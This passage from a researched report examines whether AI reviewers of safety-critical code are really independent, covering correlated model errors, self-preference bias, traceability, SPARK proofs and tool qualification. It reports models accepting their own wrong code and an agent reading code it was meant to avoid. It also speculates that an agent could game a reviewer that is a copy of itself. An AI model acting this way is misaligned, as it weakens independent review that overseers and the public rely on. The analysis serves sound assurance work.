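If failures are independent, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures. The researchers also compared the improvement from a vote among three programs with the improvement expected under independence. The vote achieved 27% of the expected improvement when one model wrote all three programs and 44% when at least two models took part. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Adding a different model is useful only if that model is also competent. Groups from a single model were slightly more reliable overall, 0.92 against 0.90,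 perhaps because strong models had more programs left after an initial screening.

### Copies, relatives and strangers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this excess may come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

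Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on these questions and by 6.6 in a second comparison of 349 models. The errors of accurate models were also more similar, even across developers. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models are distinct.

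Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check answers to mathematical, logical and factual questions. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although both are from Alibaba, so its families do not correspond exactly to developers.

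The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those it was checking. Test writing could have a similar problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites evidence that the expected results in model-written tests tend to match what a program does rather than what its authors intended. If a model writes the test for L-7 after reading faulty code, the expected result may match the faulty behavior, and the code would then pass.

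### Reviewers that favour their own work

A model may also be more lenient towards its own output. Studies of this leniency are hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own text when that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) warns. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by using hidden tests to decide which code was correct. Ten recent models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones without knowing who had written them. The models could write and run their own tests.

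Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, but only 37–52% of the wrong code from other models. They also accepted more of their own correct code, so they were more likely to accept their own code whether it was right or wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. For four of the ten reviewers, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

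Cuadron and Gupta report that the GPT models reviewed every author's programs strictly except their own, which suggests that leniency depends more on the particular model than on its developer. But using a different model did not produce a good reviewer. The best one, Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong program and accepted its correct counterpart in only 19% of pairs.

Hiding the author's identity does not stop models from favoring their own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for lenient checkers and easily missed errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the checker had produced it. In another medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges' bias toward their own output was about 8% smaller when they could see the names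 than when the names were hidden. The paper describes this bias as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition of the author.

| Study and measure | Same model or tool | Different model, tool or family |
|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues: failing pairs that fail on identical inputs | 65% (same tool) | 55% |
| Nogueira and colleagues: share of possible voting gain achieved | 27% | 44% |
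| Lu and colleagues: verifier gain | Smallest | Larger within a family, largest across families |
| Cuadron and Gupta: wrong code accepted by GPT reviewers | 68–82% | 37–52% |

These measures are not on a common scale, but they all favour a different reviewer over a copy.

The choice of reviewer still matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 116 programming tasks. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that were correct from 72% to 90%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it to 84%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, however, the correct share fell from 91% to 83% because GPT-5.5 broke working programs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that had written the material and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors,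 compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from the second model's ability rather than from its being a different model.

### Two labels for one model

Suppose an AI agent, A1, writes version 8 of the altitude alert, and A2, another agent running on the same model, reviews it. DO-178C allows a tool to do the second person's checking, so a program that compares labels would pass the review because A1 and A2 are different. But if the model interprets "within 1,000 feet" as excluding exactly 1,000 feet, both agents are likely to make the same mistake. *Who Should Verify?* (2026), which gave one model three sets of reviewer instructions, calls the results "configurations rather than independent models".

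An authority record doesn't show shared faults either. A software team and a separate safety department might subscribe to the same model. Their managers, budgets and release decisions could satisfy every condition of I3 even if the two groups' agents had all the same faults.

A checker therefore needs another record:

| What to record about each agent | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A copy reviewing its own work |
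| Developer, base model and known training sources | Related models under different names |
| Prompt and supplied documents | One misleading explanation of L-7 given to both agents |
| Earlier conversation available to the reviewer | A reviewer that starts from the author's reasoning |
| Tools and their versions | A shared simulator that hides an error |
| Label of whoever wrote the prompt | One person's misreading passed to both agents |

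Only the last row concerns people, and an identity record is enough to check it. If P1 instructs both A1 and A2, the review may reflect only one person's reading. The other rows describe machines, and a program can check many of them by comparing labels. For instance, it could require that $m(A_1) \neq m(A_2)$, where $m(A)$ is the model agent $A$ runs on.

Much of this information is easy to save during the work. Xiang and colleagues logged raw outputs, timestamps, tool versions and a digital fingerprint of every prompt. Song's records are less complete. For reviews by outside models, they show which model each session requested but not which version the provider supplied. For reviews by the original model, they do not identify the model used in each session. A safety project would have to record both missing details. Training sources are harder to document because developers often keep them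 secret.

Where the record is incomplete, a company can measure shared errors directly. Suppose it plants 200 faults in practice files, and two models miss 40 and 30 of them. By the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use, they would both miss about $40 \times 30 / 200 = 6$ faults by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2. If they miss the same 25 faults, they make a poor pair, however they are labelled. Real faults may differ from planted ones, so the test is more reliable for rejecting a pair than for approving one.

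This record could still matter for a domain-restricted system, because its builders want to limit what it learns about itself as well as about people. If such a system checks independence, its own model may appear in the record, but it doesn't need to know that. The renaming argument also applies to models, so the company can label them M1 and M2, record which ones are related, and have an ordinary program compare the labels.

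The agent that writes the code needs the record even less. If A1 learned that its reviewer was a copy of itself, it could estimate what the reviewer would accept by judging its own draft. It could then model its reviewer well without modeling any person, and the review would no longer be an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

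## How real projects and AI tools handle responsibility

A record of which model reviewed which code is useful only if the company keeps it properly. Field studies give some reason to doubt that companies would, because many projects struggle even with trace links, which connect technical items and require no information about people.

### Trace records in ordinary projects

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated ten submissions that medical device manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They concluded that the traceability information regulators receive is often so weak that it casts doubt on a product instead of supporting it. Schloss Dagstuhl's seminar report *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2015) describes what seems to be the same analysis. Every manufacturer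 had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost every submission had serious deficiencies.

The altitude alert can illustrate two of the deficiencies. If R-112 leads to L-7 but L-7 leads to no test, a path is missing. If R-112 leads only to a 3,000-line file, the link is too coarse for an assessor to tell which lines sound the tone. Other links were redundant. Together, these problems made it very hard to understand why individual links existed.

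Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2015), in *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability*, automated part of the comparison. Their method extracts from a guideline the types of item a project should have and the links it should record between them, then searches the project's data for gaps and inconsistencies. They applied it to seven safety-critical systems from the car, aviation, medical and space industries, using guidelines that included DO-178B and ISO 26262, and found that none of the systems fully conformed.

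Full conformity is a demanding test. Suppose a project has 200 requirements, each of which needs an unbroken chain of three links, and 98% of the links are present, with the gaps scattered at random. The share of complete chains is then

$$0.98^3 \approx 94\%,$$

so about 12 requirements have a broken chain. But the seminar report describes serious deficiencies in these projects too, so the problem was not just a few lost links.

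These studies compared trace links with guidelines. They did not check whether the person named on a review record had done the review, so they do not directly measure how well recorded responsibility matches practice. The match could be better than the trace links suggest, because version control systems log accounts and times automatically. It could also be worse, because a program can detect a missing link but not that P2 signed a review without reading the code.

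Researchers identified similar traceability problems in 1995 and blamed poor coordination, a lack of perceived benefit, pressure to ship and inadequate tools. The Dagstuhl seminar's organizers judged that the same problems persisted twenty years later. An AI system could help with the pressure to ship and the inadequate tools, since it can propose thousands of links with little effort, even the day before a deadline.

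According to Schloss Dagstuhl, guidelines ask for traceability for two reasons. Links are direct evidence that a project has dealt with particular hazards and indirect evidence that its engineers worked in a disciplined way. Having a model add all the links at the end improves the evidence about the product, and an assessor can still use them to find the test for R-112. But the links are then weaker evidence of how the engineers worked, because a careless project could produce an equally tidy table.

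Coordination also fails between companies. An FAA-sponsored study of requirements problems recommends clearer roles between manufacturers and suppliers. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer writes R-112 and a supplier writes L-7. If neither is assigned to decide what happens when the altimeter reading is missing, each may assume the other has decided. One line in a role record stating which company decides would prevent this.

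### AdaCore and the limits of proof

AdaCore sells compilers and verification tools for the programming language Ada. Its business includes SPARK, a subset of Ada designed so that a program called GNATprove can mathematically prove properties of the code. AdaCore's post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, dated 26 November 2026, promotes GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. According to the post, nobody should trust AI to write their code, which is why GNAT Foundry "proves every line".

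How much assurance GNATprove gives depends on which properties it proves. At the level AdaCore calls Silver, it proves that the code has no run-time errors, such as numeric overflow. At Gold, it also proves properties that someone has chosen and written into the code as *contracts*, precise statements of what the code must do.

AdaCore's engineers have described how an AI agent uses these tools to translate a program from C into Ada. The agent translates a file, compiles it and deals with any warnings. It then runs the existing tests, fixes the problems they reveal, uses GNATprove to look for violations of the Silver level, and runs the tests again. This cycle is meant to catch small mistakes that human reviewers find hard to spot, such as a loop that runs one step too far.

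In a July 2026 project, an engineer at AdaCore used an agent to help build navigation software for a simulated Mars rover. The agent proved the Silver level and wrote the Gold contracts without help, but its attempts to prove those contracts had mixed results.

An agent that writes both the code and the contract can get a perfect proof of the wrong behaviour. Let $h$ be the aircraft's altitude and $s$ the selected altitude, both in feet. If the agent misreads L-7, it may write the contract as

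$$\text{alert} \iff |h - s| < 1000,$$

when the sign should be $\leq$. If the code has the same error, it satisfies the contract, and GNATprove correctly reports success. The tone still stays silent at exactly 1,000 feet. Someone has to compare the contract with R-112, or write a test from R-112 without relying on the contract.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) provides evidence of this limit on a larger scale. AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, including cryptography, protocols for secure internet connections and a messaging client. GNATprove proved 49,280 individual statements (proof obligations), establishing that selected cryptographic routines were functionally correct and that the rest of the code was free of run-time errors. Some defects still got past the prover, and resolving them took tests with known answers, trials with other software or human review.

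Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. Reading every proof obligation, at one minute each, would take about 820 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work, so it makes sense for people to examine the specifications and leave the proofs to the prover. In the altitude alert project, P2 would approve one line of contract instead of reviewing every proof. This would require P2 to understand altitude alerts and SPARK contracts. The prover would not need any information about P2.

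Agents can also weaken a separation that the company intended. In another AdaCore post, an engineer asked an agent to write tests from requirements, as a certifiable project would. The engineer had not forbidden the agent to read the existing C++ code, so the agent read it and used it to choose test cases. The tests reached 98% coverage and exposed a bug or two, but they were no longer based on the requirements alone. The engineer recommends carefully restricting what an agent can open. A project that relies on this separation could save the agent's file access log with the tests, which would give an assessor better evidence of that separation than a label such as "test agent".

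### TASKING and AI4SDV

TASKING, a German company, sells compilers, debuggers and test tools for the small computers inside cars, aircraft and industrial machines. It announced in a February 2026 press release that customers' AI agents can operate these tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to software. Customers supply the agent, which can be a product such as Microsoft Copilot or Claude Code.

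Applied to the invented brake controller, the workflow in the press release would look roughly like this:

1. P1 asks an agent to check version 4 of the braking software.
2. The agent applies the coding standard, chooses compiler settings and compiles the code.
3. It runs the code on a virtual or physical copy of the controller and records how it executes.
4. TASKING's tools produce reports on the code's structure and behaviour, which the agent reads.
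5. The agent compares the results with the requirements, repeats earlier steps where necessary and helps to update the trace links.

TASKING acknowledges that AI can produce different results each time and expects people to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future. Its press release does not specify who approves the agent's conclusion that the software meets its requirements. In an article contributed to Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), TASKING likewise promotes "human-in-the-loop" AI as a way to speed up verification without compromising certification. "In the loop" could mean that P2 examines each failed test or clicks a button at the end of the week. Under ISO 26262, the company would have to settle this in its own safety plan.

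The European research project AI4SDV is at an earlier stage. More than 50 companies and research organizations are developing a shared set of AI tools for vehicle software, according to Fraunhofer IESE (2026), a German research institute responsible for some of the project's safety work. Planned uses include writing code and tests and finding errors in system designs. Fraunhofer IESE is also studying how AI could extract relevant information from standards, analyse how a change affects safety and connect related parts of a safety case.

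In the long term, AI4SDV's members want AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks, and they hope to reduce errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%. One of the project's research questions is how engineers should review and correct the AI's output. Jan Reich, who leads safety engineering at the institute, points out that faster coding achieves little if the safety case is ready only months later.

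| Work | What the AI produces | What checks it | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCore's agent projects | Code, contracts, proofs and tests | Compiler, tests and GNATprove | Set the task and judge the results |
| TASKING's workflow | Compiler settings, test runs, execution records and help with trace links | Compiler, debugger and test tools | Stay "in the loop"; the press release names no approver |
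| AI4SDV (planned) | Code, tests, safety analyses and links within safety cases | Methods still under study | Review and correct the output |

The company that uses the tools still has to supply the names, competence and signatures. Its version control system can record that P1 started the agent and that P2 accepted the change. Its managers decide whether P2 is competent to approve agent-written code for an ASIL D function, and P2 signs.

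The competence decision may become harder. P2 may have reviewed C code for six years but never read a SPARK contract, and finding a mistake in a contract takes different skills from finding one in a loop. So the company may need new entries in its competence record even though the AI does most of the writing.

### When nobody has to trust the tool

Compilers, provers and language models can all introduce or miss errors. *Tool qualification* means showing that a project can rely on a tool when nobody otherwise checks its output. Under DO-178C, a project has to qualify a tool only if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process without verifying the output. DO-330 sets out how to do this at five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software:

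| Effect of an error in the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the project uses its results to justify omitting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a language model writes the altitude alert as Level A software. If P2 reviews the code against L-7, someone else writes and runs the tests, and the project completes all its other checks, the model does not need qualification. People are checking its code as they would a junior programmer's. If the company instead drops P2's review because the model rarely makes mistakes, the model needs qualification at TQL-1.

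Qualifying an AI model at TQL-1 would be very hard. At that level, DO-330 calls for much the same evidence about the tool as DO-178C does about Level A software, including requirements, design, reviews and independent checks. The company would need process evidence from the model's developer, with a record of who wrote and who verified each item. Nobody knows how to write detailed requirements for billions of trained weights and trace each weight to one of them, so checking the model's output is the practical choice.

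If the company uses GNATprove to do part of P2's review, the tool needs TQL-5 because it could miss an error but cannot put one into the aircraft. It needs TQL-4 if the company also uses the proofs to justify omitting other work. At TQL-5, the company states what the tool has to do and shows that it does so in the project's own environment, but doesn't need the vendor's development records.

ISO 26262 uses a different calculation with a similar result. The project team first determines whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go undetected. If so, the team estimates how likely other measures are to prevent or catch the tool's mistake. High confidence gives tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard recommends methods such as testing the tool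 or evaluating how its vendor developed it, depending on the ASIL.

The high-confidence judgement deserves scrutiny when AI also does the checking. A company could claim TCL1 for a model that writes braking code on the grounds that a second agent reviews all the code, but the claim is much weaker than it looks if both agents run on the same model.

Formally proven code still needs other checks. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes an agent that worked with the SPARK prover and lists the checks that remain after proof: checking how the compiler turned the proven source into executable code, observing the software as it runs, and considering whether the prover itself has faults. NVIDIA has published a process for using SPARK under ISO 26262 that includes an analysis of how the project uses its tools and a trace to the assumptions behind GNATprove's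 results. The process also defines local and global peer review, so people are still involved.

These rules change which people a project has to document. If a company checks everything a model writes, it can treat the model as a named item with a version number and ignore the organization that trained it. It then needs good records of its own checkers, because the whole argument depends on them. If it relies on unchecked output, it needs evidence about the tool, including, at the stricter levels, how the vendor's staff worked. Neither route requires a human model of P2 or of the engineers who built the tool.

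### Regulators on AI in development

Most regulatory work on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs in an aircraft or helps people operate one. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. In June it extended its concept paper on AI to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

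None of this is a rule about AI that writes aircraft software. EASA intends to regulate AI across regulated aviation activities, which include aircraft design, so a later proposal could cover engineering tools. EASA has at least looked at such tools. Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026, according to Ryan, but being a finalist is not regulatory approval.

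For now, a company that uses AI to write airborne software has to follow the same rules as for any other tool. The FAA and EASA both recognized DO-330 alongside DO-178C in their 2017 guidance, which predates the current use of language models. The guidance neither bans AI-written code nor gives it an easier route, so an applicant can either check the output or qualify the tool.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is mainly about assuring AI itself, but one of its guiding principles is to avoid personification. That principle suits compliance records, where "Agent A1 approved version 8" would be a poor entry if it left no person or company answerable for the decision.

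Technical report TR 5469, published jointly by ISO and IEC, also in 2024, distinguishes more explicitly between AI inside a safety function and AI that helps people design one. However, a technical report sets no requirements, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers AI only as part of the product. The current edition puts a tool whose output contributes to the executable code in T3, the strictest of three classes, whether or not the tool uses AI.

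No certified project appears to have disclosed that AI wrote its code or compliance documents. TASKING names no certified product in its press release, Philipp worked on security software, and AI4SDV has yet to report results. The lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that no such project exists, since companies seldom publish their life cycle data. The tool rules also make disclosure less likely. If engineers checked everything a model wrote, the company would not have to qualify the model, and the model might appear in the project's records only in a list of tools.
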